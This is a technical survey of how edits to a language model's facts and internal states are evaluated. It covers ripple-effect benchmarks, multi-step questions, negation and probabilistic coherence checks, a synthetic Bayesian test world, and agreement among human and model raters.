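These failures call for different responses. If the model gives the answer from before the edit, that suggests the edit did not affect the fact in question, while unrelated text suggests the edit caused damage. Declining to answer may be reasonable when the edit leaves several possibilities open, so a judge should check for this before counting a refusal as a failure.

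### Whether newer methods do better

The models in these experiments are now old, and editing methods have improved, but logical consequences remained difficult. Dong and colleagues tested four editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the popular subset. All four made the model give the new fact in at least 98.8% of cases, but accuracy on logical generalization was only 18.6% to 23.7%.

ChainEdit tries to fix this by editing the consequences too:

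1. Search Wikidata for patterns that could serve as rules, such as "a person's mother is the father's spouse."
2. Ask a language model how generally each rule holds, and keep those it labels "true" or "usually true."
3. When an edit triggers a rule, ask the model for the missing fact. If Alice's father becomes Carol, for instance, ask for Carol's spouse.
4. Edit the original fact and its consequences together.

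With MEMIT, this raised accuracy on logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%, although the share of successful edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. An improved version of MEMIT avoided most of that loss and reached 61.5% accuracy. The gain shows that the rules find many of the right consequences. ChainEdit inserts these consequences directly, so the result is not evidence that the model can infer them from one changed fact.

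Dong and colleagues also found a flaw in questions based on a knowledge graph. Suppose the edit is that X graduated from a certain university, and the question asks where X is located. The expected answer depends on the university's location in Wikidata. If the model's stored location for the university is a different city, its answer will count as wrong even if it follows correctly from that location.

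They tried three remedies: removing such questions, replacing the intermediate fact with the model's own version, and stating that fact in the prompt. With the improved MEMIT alone, stating the fact raised combined accuracy on the two compositionality criteria from 33.2% to 68.4%, but accuracy on logical generalization rose only from 19.3% to 33.1%. Many failures to combine facts therefore seem to come from difficulty retrieving the second fact, whereas most failures to apply a logical rule seem to have some other cause.

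Park, Kim and Jo designed their method, SUIT, to confine each edit to the parts of the activations that matter most for the new fact. They tested 100 single edits from the popular subset.

| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Compositionality I | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Compositionality II | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
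| Preservation | 7.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Relation specificity | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

Averaging the six criteria would give AlphaEdit and SUIT about 54% or 55% each, but most of that comes from aliases and preservation. They got about three-quarters or more of the logical generalization questions wrong. No method correctly answered any question that reached the edited fact through another subject. MEMIT's 13.1% on aliases is surprisingly low, given that it scored 75.7% in Dong and colleagues' experiment and at least 86.8% in the original one. The experiments probably differed in more than the choice of model, so a ranking that combined scores from separate papers would be unreliable.

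In 2026, a study measured the benefits and the damage of each edit together. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, edited single facts in GPT-J with five methods. They counted two things:

positive ripple rate = (related facts that take their correct new value) / (all related facts that should change)

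negative ripple rate = (facts that were right before the edit and wrong after it) / (all facts that should stay the same)

On average, the edits updated about 63% of the facts that should change, but damaged about 65% of those that should stay. AlphaEdit updated more than average (66.8%) and also did the most damage (71.2%). MEMIT updated fewer facts (58.2%) but also damaged fewer, so a judge who looked only at updates would have ranked AlphaEdit well above it.

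The damage tended to be greater when the model had similar representations of the facts that should stay unchanged. The researchers grouped existing edits instead of varying this similarity in an experiment, so they treat the pattern as a correlation.

They also developed a method that plans changes to the target fact and related facts together. It outperformed nine other methods on all five RippleEdits measures other than the success of the edit itself. But every method received the related facts as additional edits, so the scores aren't comparable with those from single-fact edits and don't show that a model can work out consequences for itself. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't guarantee correct answers about facts outside the set it edits, and suggest testing on related facts held back from the edit. Anyone judging an edit should do the same, because a consequence used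 to make the edit is no longer an independent test of it.

### Questions that take several steps

Another benchmark, *MQuAKE* (2023), contains questions that combine the edited fact with one or more others. For example, after an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, the model has to name the river that flows through the museum's city. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) describes one version with 1,000 cases each of two-step, three-step and four-step questions. Another set has 1,868 cases based on facts that changed over time. Each case has three wordings of its question.

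For the facts that changed over time, every method except ordinary training made GPT-J recall the new fact almost perfectly, but its accuracy on multi-step questions fell well below the unedited model's. Accuracy improved substantially when the model wrote out its reasoning, which suggests that it had stored the new fact but had trouble using it without first writing it out. Making more edits at once lowered accuracy further.

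A wrong answer to a two-step question doesn't show which step failed. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore asks three questions for each case: one about the edited fact, one about the other fact, and one that combines them. If the edit moves the Louvre to Rome, the separate questions would be which city the Louvre is in and which river flows through Rome. A model that gets both right but still names the Seine when asked which river flows through the Louvre's city has failed to combine the two facts. The paper also separates the 240 cases in which the edited fact comes first from the 359 in which it comes second, as in "In which city is the museum that houses the Mona Lisa?"

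A model can also answer correctly even if the edit failed. France and Italy both use the euro, so a model that still places the Louvre in Paris can correctly name the currency used there. *PokeMQA* (2023) counts an answer only if the model also states every intermediate answer correctly, which requires the model to write out its steps in a fixed form. A judge who needs a one-word answer can instead choose questions whose answers differ under the old and new facts.

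### Testing an edited situation

Most of these questions would work for a state edit, but they have to be asked differently. After a lasting edit, each question can be a new prompt. For a state edit, the judge has to add one question to the end of the original text, apply the edit and record the answer, then start again from the original text for the next question. If the model answered several questions in a row, its first answer would become part of the text, and later answers could rely on that answer instead of the edited activations. Written reasoning causes the same problem, because once the model has written "the key is in the player's pocket," it can read the new location from its own words.

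Huang, Liu and colleagues used the RippleEdits questions to test SAKE, which edits facts by steering activations. On LLaMA3, SAKE scored 62.5% on logical generalization, compared with 60.5% for AlphaEdit, which changes weights. SAKE also preserved unrelated facts about the subject slightly better (58.7% against 55.7%). This was the comparison in which every method also received the related facts. It therefore shows that the questions can be used to test activation edits, but not that steering one fact also changes the facts that follow from it.

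Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, tested a two-step consequence more directly in 2025. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first identify Texas and then its capital, Austin. The researchers replaced the model's features for Texas (activation patterns associated with that concept) with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento." The edit targeted the state, so the new capital is evidence that a later step used the edited state.

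The answer "Sacramento" still fits more than one situation. The model might now place Dallas in California, or it might be treating the question as if it were about a Californian city. If the edit is meant to change where Dallas is, a judge would need to ask further questions about the city, such as which state's governor its residents elect. If the aim is only to find out whether the model computes the answer in two steps, asking for the capital is enough.

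For the story about the brass key and the oak chest, no knowledge graph exists, so the judge has to write the facts and rules by hand. The passage gives triplets such as (brass key, Location, oak chest), (silver coin, Location, oak chest) and (brass key, Opens, garden door). After the edit puts the key in the player's pocket, the six criteria lead to questions like these:

| Criterion | Question about the key story | Expected answer |
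|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Is the player carrying the brass key? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | Is the key inside something made of oak? | No |
| Compositionality II | Where is the only object that opens the garden door? | In the player's pocket |
| Subject aliasing | Where is the door key? | In the player's pocket |
| Preservation | What is in the chest? | The silver coin, but not the key |
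| Relation specificity | What metal is the key made of? | Brass |

The question about oak shows that a story may contain few facts about a new object. A knowledge graph would usually have more, but this passage doesn't describe the pocket. The judge can require the model to say that the key is no longer inside something made of oak, but can't require it to name a particular fabric.

Time matters more here than in RippleEdits, because two people usually remain siblings for life, while a key stays in a pocket only until someone takes it out. Each question therefore has to refer to the moment given in the specification. It should also state any conditions its rule depends on, such as a working lock, so that a model isn't marked wrong for answering that the lock might be broken.

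ChainEdit's labels offer one way to sort the rules. "An object in someone's pocket moves when that person moves" is true whenever the object stays in the pocket, so its consequences can be required answers. "People know what is in their pockets" is only usually true, so the question about the player's knowledge has no required answer. ChainEdit keeps both kinds of rule because the new facts it inserts only have to be likely. A judge has to be stricter, because a rule with exceptions may lead it to mark a correct answer wrong.

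The judge should also check that the unedited model can draw each conclusion. For the key, the prompt would state its new location and ask whether the player can unlock the garden door without opening the chest. If the model still answers wrongly, the question can't show whether the edit worked. Dong and colleagues similarly stated the intermediate fact in one version of RippleEdits, but here the prompt states the edited fact.

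Even a large set of questions covers only some of the facts that an edit might affect. RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edited one, and Wikidata may be incomplete or out of date. Cohen and colleagues point out that changing the capital of France should not alter the population of Poland, but the benchmark doesn't check this. They consider such a test hard to build because there are so many facts and it is unclear how to determine automatically which of them an edit should affect. A short story involves fewer facts, so the judge can test every one that the passage states. But the passage also implies facts that it doesn't state, and someone still has to decide which of those depend on where the key is.

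## Checking answers against one another and against probability theory

The specification for the brass key leaves open whether the player knows where the key is, so a judge has to accept either answer. But if the edited model answers "yes" both when asked whether the player knows and when asked whether the player has no idea, at least one of those answers is wrong. Coherence is the agreement of a model's answers with one another, whether or not they are true, so a judge can test it without knowing the correct answers.

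### Statements that contradict each other

The simplest test pairs a statement with its negation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied it to nine recent knowledge-editing methods in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. One of their edits changes Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English. After this edit, the model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with something other than "English". They also made the opposite edit, that her native language is not English, and again tried the prompt with and without "not". The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the answer named in the edit, on a version of the CounterFact dataset.

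| Statement used for the edit | Prompt | Answers "English" (range over nine methods) | Is this answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "... is English" | "... is" | 95.6–98.4% | Yes |
| "... is English" | "... is not" | 66.9–76.7% | No |
| "... is not English" | "... is not" | 96.0–97.8% | Yes |
| "... is not English" | "... is" | 75.6–86.4% | No |

The edits seem mostly to have linked a name to a word, even when "not" came between them. The size of the problem depends on the data. On another dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, the error in the second row occurred in only 4.2–8.2% of cases, but the error in the last row was still common (34.2–55.8%). A judge also needs to know how often the unedited model gives the same answer, because "English" was already a good ending for the negated sentence before the edit. The paper's main results don't include this figure.

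A model can also contradict itself when the form of the question changes. Liu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct full sentences stating the edited facts and asked whether each was true or false. After MEMIT edits, the model completed 93.4% of the CounterFact sentences correctly but judged only 37.3% of them true. Each model had received 2,000 edits to its weights, so accumulated damage may explain part of the gap.

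Many relations have an inverse that can also be checked. If the brass key is in the player's pocket, the pocket contains the brass key. Language models often learn a fact in only one direction, a failure called the reversal curse. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial facts about related entities. Some models developed a bilinear structure, in which each relation works like a matrix that connects the representations of two entities. Editing a fact in these models also changed the reverse fact, while editing models without the structure led to contradictions. A contradiction may therefore come from how a model stores facts rather than from a poor choice of editing method.

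Changing a thing's category should also change the properties that follow from that category. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tests this with 976 edits that move familiar things into new categories. One edit makes a Siamese a kind of dog, and the model then has to complete "A sound a Siamese makes is" with "bark," "chirp," "meow" or "moo." The edit mentions only the new category, so the model has to infer that a Siamese barks.

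Consistency is the share of correct answers about properties that the new category has but the old one lacked, such as barking, and invariance is the share for properties that both categories have, such as fur. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

| Measure | Llama-2 7B, no edit | Ordinary training | ROME | "Imagine that" prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | Not tested |
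| Consistency | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Invariance | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

After ordinary training, the model nearly always gave the new category but did no better than chance on the properties that follow from it. The 19 people in the study did far better, but their instructions explained that a thing inherits the properties of its new category, while the models' prompt did not. The people's score shows that the answers are clear to someone who knows the rule.

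*TAXI* also reverses the question, asking the model to complete sentences such as "One type of cow is a" after an edit that reclassifies a Labrador as a cow. The model answered correctly in 5% of cases after ordinary training, 10% after ROME and 100% with the prompt. Powell and colleagues distrust the perfect score, because merely mentioning a Labrador in the prompt makes "Labrador" a more likely answer.

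These scores measure each answer separately, so they don't quite test coherence. A model that still answers that the Siamese is a cat and that it meows has failed the edit, but it hasn't contradicted itself. To measure coherence, a judge should count the answer about the sound only when the model gives the new category.

The rule behind a question drawn from a knowledge graph must have no exceptions. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) generate questions from patterns that a program finds in a knowledge graph, such as the tendency of married people to share a citizenship. When an edit makes the actress Valerie Hobson Australian instead of British, the expected answer for her husband's citizenship becomes Australian too. But an Australian can have a British husband, so a model that leaves him British is still coherent. Their results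 also can't show much about the consequences of edits, because after edits with ROME, their GPT-2 models gave exactly the expected answer to fewer than 8% of questions about the edited facts themselves.

### Probabilities that do not fit together

Yes-or-no answers hide how confident a model is. To compare degrees of confidence, a judge needs the probability that the model assigns to a whole statement, not just to the next token. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, suggest asking "Is it the case that p?" and computing

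credence in p = P(agreement) / (P(agreement) + P(disagreement))

where credence means strength of belief. Agreement covers every way of saying yes, although "yes" and "no" alone give an approximation. If "yes" has a probability of 0.45, "no" has 0.15 and the rest goes to evasive replies, the credence is 0.75. This measures what the model would answer, so it would be misleading for a model that lies.

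Credences in alternatives that exclude one another and cover every possibility must sum to 1. For example, the brass key is in the pocket, in the chest or somewhere else. If the judge asks about each place separately and gets 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the total is 1.2, so at least one credence is too high. The judge has to ask separate questions because the probabilities in a single next-word prediction always sum to 1.

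Other sets of answers look reasonable until someone does the arithmetic. Take the story in which Maria walks home, and suppose an edit has made the street wet. Under the belief revision reading it may have rained, but nothing says how likely that is. With invented numbers, the edited model might answer like this:

| Question | Credence in "yes" |
|---|---|
| Did it rain? | 0.6 |
| If it rained, did Maria open an umbrella? | 0.8 |
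| If it did not rain, did Maria open an umbrella? | 0.1 |
| Did Maria open an umbrella? | 0.3 |

No single answer is strange. But the first three determine the fourth:

P(umbrella) = P(rain) × P(umbrella if rain) + P(no rain) × P(umbrella if no rain)
= 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1
= 0.52

The model's answer of 0.3 makes an umbrella less likely than rain and an umbrella together, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Someone who bet according to these numbers would sell for 30 cents a ticket that pays $1 if Maria opened an umbrella, and buy for 48 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it rained and she opened an umbrella. Whenever the second ticket pays, so does the first, so they would always lose at least 18 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes that one exists exactly when a set of beliefs is incoherent.

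The arithmetic shows that the answers conflict, but not which one is wrong. Raising the last credence to 0.52 would make the set coherent, but so would lowering the probability of rain to about 0.29. A judge needs some other standard to identify the wrong answer.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* distinguishes between asking for the probabilities in separate conversations and asking for all of them in one. A single conversation is an easier test of coherence because the model can read its earlier answers and make later ones consistent with them. This is another reason to restart from the original text for each question about a state edit.

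### A small world with exact probabilities

To check that 0.52 is the right probability, and not just consistent with the other answers, a judge needs a world whose probabilities are known. Hase and colleagues built one from Wikidata. Their program generates short sentences about real names, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture," and makes some facts depend on others. A person's place of education affects their occupation, and their birthplace affects their citizenship. A player's position affects their team, a sport affects the time zone, and a thing's type affects its country.

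The resulting corpus has 204 million tokens and covers 100,000 true facts. It is deliberately noisy, in that each fact gets ten simple sentences, of which at least six give the true answer and the rest may give a different one. Other sentences label claims true or false or combine them with "and," "or" and "not." The researchers trained a transformer with 83 million weights on this corpus alone, until it had memorized more than 90% of the facts.

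They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. Bayesian models start with a probability for each possibility and revise it as evidence arrives, and the revised value is called the posterior. In this one, every possible answer begins with a count of 1 and gains 1 for each sentence that supports it:

P(answer) = (1 + sentences that give this answer) / (possible answers + all sentences about the fact)

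An edit is treated as a batch of extra sentences supporting the new answer. In the reported results, the batch is the smallest that raises the posterior probability of the edited fact to at least 0.95.

In a smaller version with only three schools, suppose the corpus has ten sentences about where Arthur Green studied. Seven name the architecture school and three name the music school. The edit changes the answer to the music school. After n extra sentences naming the music school, its posterior probability is (4 + n)/(13 + n), which first reaches 0.95 when n is 167.

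| School | Sentences in the corpus | Before the edit | After the edit | Chance that a graduate is a musician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 7 | 8/13 = 0.615 | 8/180 = 0.044 | 0.1 |
| Music | 3 | 4/13 = 0.308 | 171/180 = 0.950 | 0.8 |
| Law | 0 | 1/13 = 0.077 | 1/180 = 0.006 | 0.1 |

The last column is invented here, but in the experiment it comes from counting the occupations of everyone who went to each school. To get the probability that Green is a musician, multiply each school's probability by the last column and add the results:

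before: (8 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1) / 13 = 0.315

after: (8 × 0.1 + 171 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1) / 180 = 0.765

The edited model should therefore give a probability of 0.765. If the probability stays near 0.3, the edit has not had the consequence it should. A jump to 0.99 makes the top answer right but the probability too high, and checking against a knowledge graph that lists only right answers would not catch that error.

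Hase and colleagues edited the language model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. They used a matrix of rank 1, the simplest possible addition, and 40 training steps per edit. The table covers the edits that should have changed the answer about a dependent fact, such as the person's occupation. The gap is the average difference between the model's probability and the posterior.

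| Fact tested | Top answer matches the key, before | After | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The dependent fact | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same relation, another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Another relation, another subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The correct answers changed after the edits, and the model's answers mostly seem to have stayed the same, so the fall from 97% to 1% may not mean that the edits severely damaged the model. In one example, an edit changed where Grace Stone Coates was educated. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change. Across all 5,000 test cases, accuracy on dependent facts fell only from 93% to 76%, partly because about half the edits repeated what the corpus already said.

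The model's probability of completing a sentence a certain way should also have equaled its probability of calling the completed sentence true, but the two differed by 0.40 on average before the edits and 0.52 afterward. Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in much larger models trained on ordinary text, so it isn't unique to this artificial language.

Checks on "not," "and" and "or" gave average errors of 0.21 to 0.34, and the edits barely changed these errors. The formulas for "and" and "or" multiply the probabilities of two statements, which is correct only if the statements are independent. If one statement has a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.8, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and it is 0.56 only if they are independent. Hase and colleagues paired each edited fact with a random sentence, so independence was usually a fair assumption. It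 would be a poor assumption for two facts from the same short story, where a judge should accept any value in the possible range.

The main advantage of this setting is that it provides a correct degree of belief for facts that an edit makes likely but not certain. Its disadvantages are that the sentences are artificial, the model is small and has little grasp of logic, and the researchers chose the dependencies. They picked pairs of relations that often occur together in Wikidata, which is why a sport affects a time zone in their data. They acknowledge that a different Bayesian model, such as one in which graduates of similar universities tend to have similar jobs, would give different posteriors.

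One choice in the answer key may make the language model look worse than it is. The key derives Green's occupation from his school and the jobs of all its graduates, but gives no special weight to sentences about his own job. A model trained on several sentences saying that Green is an architect has some reason to keep that answer after learning that he went to music school. The 1% score is therefore strong evidence that the edit did not spread as the key requires, but weaker evidence that the model's answers were unreasonable.

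### Whether an edited model has to be coherent

Coherent answers don't establish that an edit worked, so the judge has to check the target fact first. A model may be perfectly coherent if it ignores the edit and still describes the key as in the chest, or if it puts the key under the table and answers every question accordingly. Even a model that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 passes the test that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1, although it fails once three places for the key each get 0.5, because the total exceeds 1.

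A successful edit may not have to leave the model coherent. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text doesn't have to be consistent. Its training data contradicts itself, unlike the world people learn from, so a model that has learned the data well should contradict itself too. Hofweber and colleagues think consistency can become a requirement when further training rewards truthful answers, since contradictory answers can't all be true.

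Part of this dispute doesn't matter for judging state edits. Although text on the internet is full of contradictions, a short story about a key is usually consistent, so even a pure text predictor should continue it consistently. But after the edit, the key is still in the chest in the prompt, while the edited activations represent it as being in the pocket. The model may answer some questions from the prompt and others from the edited activations. Such contradictions suggest that the edit changed only part of what the model uses.

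Other contradictions predate the edit. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which unedited language models violated the martingale property, which Bayesian learners must satisfy in such experiments. The property requires a learner's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after the next observation, so a learner that expects new evidence to raise its estimate on average should already have raised it.

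*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models follow the theorem more closely when they update their probabilities on new evidence. It measured this by the correlation between the expected and actual changes. That correlation would be perfect even if every change were half as large as it should be, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are right.

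Hase and colleagues give three possible reasons for incoherence after an edit: the editing method failed, the model can't keep its beliefs consistent, or the model is imitating the many people who wrote its training data. Asking the unedited model the same questions about a rewritten text helps distinguish the first reason from the other two. In Maria's story, the edited model's credence for the umbrella was 0.22 too low. If the unedited model's credence were already 0.15 too low after it read that the street was wet, only the remaining 0.07 would be evidence against the edit.

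They also point out that consistency takes computation. A person who makes one confusing observation doesn't stop to work out all its consequences, and a model that acts in the world shouldn't either. A method that reaches higher coherence by checking thousands of related facts should be compared with other methods using the same amount of computation.

Recent tests look for contradictions between different uses of a fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 24 false facts, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked it to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest. Training on 40,000 invented documents that agreed with the fact worked much better. In a related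 test, *SAKE* (2025) checks whether its activation-steering edits hold up when a prompt casts doubt on the new fact.

Even the training on documents left some contradictions. One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and it used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A judge who had asked only for solutions would have called the edit a success. However, asking for errors implies that the text contains some, which is a reason to doubt the law, so the change of answer is not purely incoherent. Answers this long and varied can't be reduced to a "yes" or a number, so Slocum and colleagues had another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, decide whether each one fit the true fact or the false one, and they left out ambiguous answers.

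## Having people or other models judge free text

Under the specification for the brass key, the player can do almost anything next. Suppose the edited model continues the story with "The player took the brass key from a coat pocket and unlocked the garden door. Across the room, the oak chest stood open." A program could search the passage for "key" and "pocket," but a reader is needed to notice that the chest should still be closed and to decide whether that counts as a mistake.

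Stories, advice and dialogue usually need a person or model to judge them, because many different outputs would suit the edited state. Short questions take less work to score, but good short answers don't guarantee good paragraphs. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) compared scores on the usual short tests of knowledge editing with ratings of whole passages. The highest correlation was 0.17, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the outputs and 0 would mean no relationship.

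### Ranking passages

Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare passages from three versions of GPT-2 XL: the original, one edited with ROME to hold a false fact, and one taught the same fact through ordinary training with a limit on how much the weights could change. Three volunteers read the passages for each of 50 false facts. They marked the passages most and least consistent with the false fact, then the most and least fluent. The order of the versions changed from one fact to the next so that the volunteers could not learn which was which.

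Human evaluators were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME as the more consistent of the two edited versions, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as the more fluent. The automatic measures did not detect this loss of fluency, and a single question about overall quality might not have revealed it either.

One of the edits turned the ice hockey player Marián Hossa into a baseball player. In the ROME passage, Hossa complains about his fastball, but the passage also describes him as the first African-American in the big leagues. All three volunteers ranked this passage first for both consistency and fluency. They were following their instructions, which were to judge whether a passage fit a world where the new fact was true. The instructions did not mention facts that should stay the same.

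A ranking also can't show that every passage is bad. Volunteers were told to break ties by looking for small differences, so one passage always came first. For another edit, the three volunteers agreed on the ranking for consistency but put the passages in three different orders for fluency.

### Rating passages on a scale

Rosati and colleagues used a scale instead, and asked about more than the target fact. For each edit, a model writes one passage about the subject and another about something closely related. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the second passage is about the Champ de Mars, the park beside the tower. Raters then score each of nine statements from 1 to 7. The statements cover whether the passages fit the new fact, keep the old facts, contradict themselves or each other, stay on topic and sound natural.

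Eight computer science students rated 72 passages about 12 edits. A third came from the unedited Llama-2-7b-chat, a third from the same model after a ROME edit, and the researchers wrote the rest as if the new fact were true. The human-written passages scored highest. The ROME-edited model's passages scored below the unedited model's on most questions, but not on those about the new fact or staying on topic.

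The students often disagreed. The table reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when raters agree no more often than chance. The last column compares people with DeBERTaV3, a smaller language model that Rosati and colleagues trained to give the same ratings.

| What the raters judged | Agreement among people | Agreement between people and the trained model |
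|---|---|---|
| Fit with the new fact | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Fit with the old facts | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Naturalness | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Staying on topic | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Contradictions between the passages | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Contradictions within a passage | −0.02 | 0.12 |

Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers replaced some students who agreed poorly with the others or always chose the middle of the scale. Overall agreement was about 0.30 before the replacements and rose to only about 0.35 afterward.

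People agreed much more on narrower questions. In a separate task, annotators read a passage and one claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome." They decided whether the passage supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and highlighted the sentences that determined their answer. Alpha was 0.63 to 0.65. The annotators were four of the researchers, so familiarity with the project may explain some of the improvement, but it is also easier to check one claim than to score a whole passage.

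The survey's worked examples conflict where the specification leaves a consequence unclear. A passage that puts the Champ de Mars in Rome, near the tower, gets the top rating for fitting the new fact. But a passage that puts the park in Rome gets the bottom rating for keeping the old facts, because the park used to be in Paris. A model can do well on both questions only by leaving the park in Paris, away from the tower. Rosati and colleagues accept that some edits should change other facts, but they don't tell raters which ones.

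The trained model then rated 600 passages for each editing method. With Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME raised the average score for the new fact from 2.2 to 5.4 in passages about the subject, but lowered the score for old facts from 3.5 to 1.9. Giving the model the new fact in the prompt produced scores of 4.7 for the new fact and 3.4 for old facts. Some of ROME's drop may be appropriate, since an edit can require other facts to change. But the researchers also read 200 of the lowest-rated passages from all the methods and found plain errors, including three that a check of the target fact alone could have missed. After an edit to Paul Guimard's birthplace, one passage described a Russian cosplayer of the same name, born in the 1980s. A passage about Milan, which an edit had moved to Japan, began calling the city Tokyo. Another credited the iPod to Nintendo in one sentence and to Apple in the next.

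Rosati and colleagues also report that the automatic consistency score from the ROME paper had no apparent relationship with people's ratings of the old facts. This result is less damaging than it sounds because the score measures vocabulary related to the new property, not old facts.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raters can agree often just because one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two raters sort the same items into categories. Suppose two people read 50 continuations of the brass key story and decide whether each one fits the target fact or contradicts it. With invented numbers:

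| | Rater B: fits | Rater B: contradicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: fits | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Rater A: contradicts | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 passages, or 80%. But each rater chose "fits" 70% of the time. If they had given the same number of each answer at random, both would have chosen "fits" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of passages and "contradicts" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would have agreed on 58%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that they covered:

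κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
= (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58)
= 0.52

Now suppose the same raters check whether each passage keeps the coin in the chest. Both choose "fits" for 40 passages. In the other 10, each rater finds a contradiction in five where the other finds none, so they never agree on a contradiction. They again agree on 80% of passages, but chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is −0.11.

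Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and also works with more than two raters and with scales. This correction helps explain an odd result above. When rating contradictions within a passage, the trained model was within one point of people's ratings 94% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.12. Most passages scored close to 7 on this question, so being within a point required little skill. When errors are this rare, evaluators need to add passages with known errors to find out whether raters can detect them.

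A high kappa doesn't make the answers right, either. Two raters who misread the specification in the same way will agree perfectly.

### Two defensible readings

Raters often disagree for reasons other than carelessness. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked raters to judge on a sliding scale whether one statement follows from another, using examples from five popular datasets. Disagreements often persisted as the researchers collected more ratings and varied how much context the raters saw, so hiring more raters would not have removed them.

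Readers could reasonably disagree about the open chest. Some would call it a contradiction, because the lid is closed in the specification. Others would point out that the lid only had to be closed just after the last sentence of the original text, and that the player could have opened the chest before going to the door. If six of ten raters choose "contradicts," a majority vote records an error and hides the other reading. The judge should report the split and check whether the specification settles the question, which it doesn't here.

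Not every split among raters should be treated this way. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) found that crowdworkers disagreed for a different reason. They had trouble imagining a scenario other than the first one that came to mind, and usually only one answer was correct. A judge can distinguish the two cases by asking raters for their reasons. A rater who chose "contradicts" only because they hadn't considered that the player might open the chest may change their answer, while one who thinks a story should mention such an action probably won't.

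Averaging can be as misleading as voting when the answer is a probability. Suppose an edit makes the street wet in Maria's story, and raters estimate the chance that she opened an umbrella. If half of them treat the wet street as evidence of rain and answer 0.9, and the others treat it as an isolated change and answer 0.1, the average is 0.5, which none of them believes. Hase and colleagues warn about such two-peaked distributions. They also warn that people who are very uncertain may give poorly calibrated probabilities, so events they call 80% likely might not happen 80% of the time. Raters can judge that an umbrella is more likely after the edit, but they are a poor source for the exact probability.

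People may also accept a passage because its general meaning seems right. In *Cognitive Twins* (2026), participants judged text about their own ways of thinking, and their scores were about seven percentage points higher than an automatic measure's. In interviews, they often accepted a statement if its core meaning felt accurate. The higher scores are weak evidence of leniency, because automatic measures can penalize harmless differences in wording. The Hossa passage is clearer evidence, since it combined the right sport with an invented biography and still won on every criterion.

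### Language models as raters

Each of Rosati and colleagues' students took about an hour to rate nine pairs of passages, so researchers who need thousands of ratings often use another language model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used one to judge edits to a chatbot's representation of its user. They trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and built a dashboard where users could see and change these readings.

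To test the edits, they wrote 30 questions for each attribute whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, for example once with its representation of the user pushed toward "male" and once toward "female." GPT-4 was then asked to match each reply to its edit. It succeeded for 93% to 100% of questions with the better set of probes and 80% to 93% with the other, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

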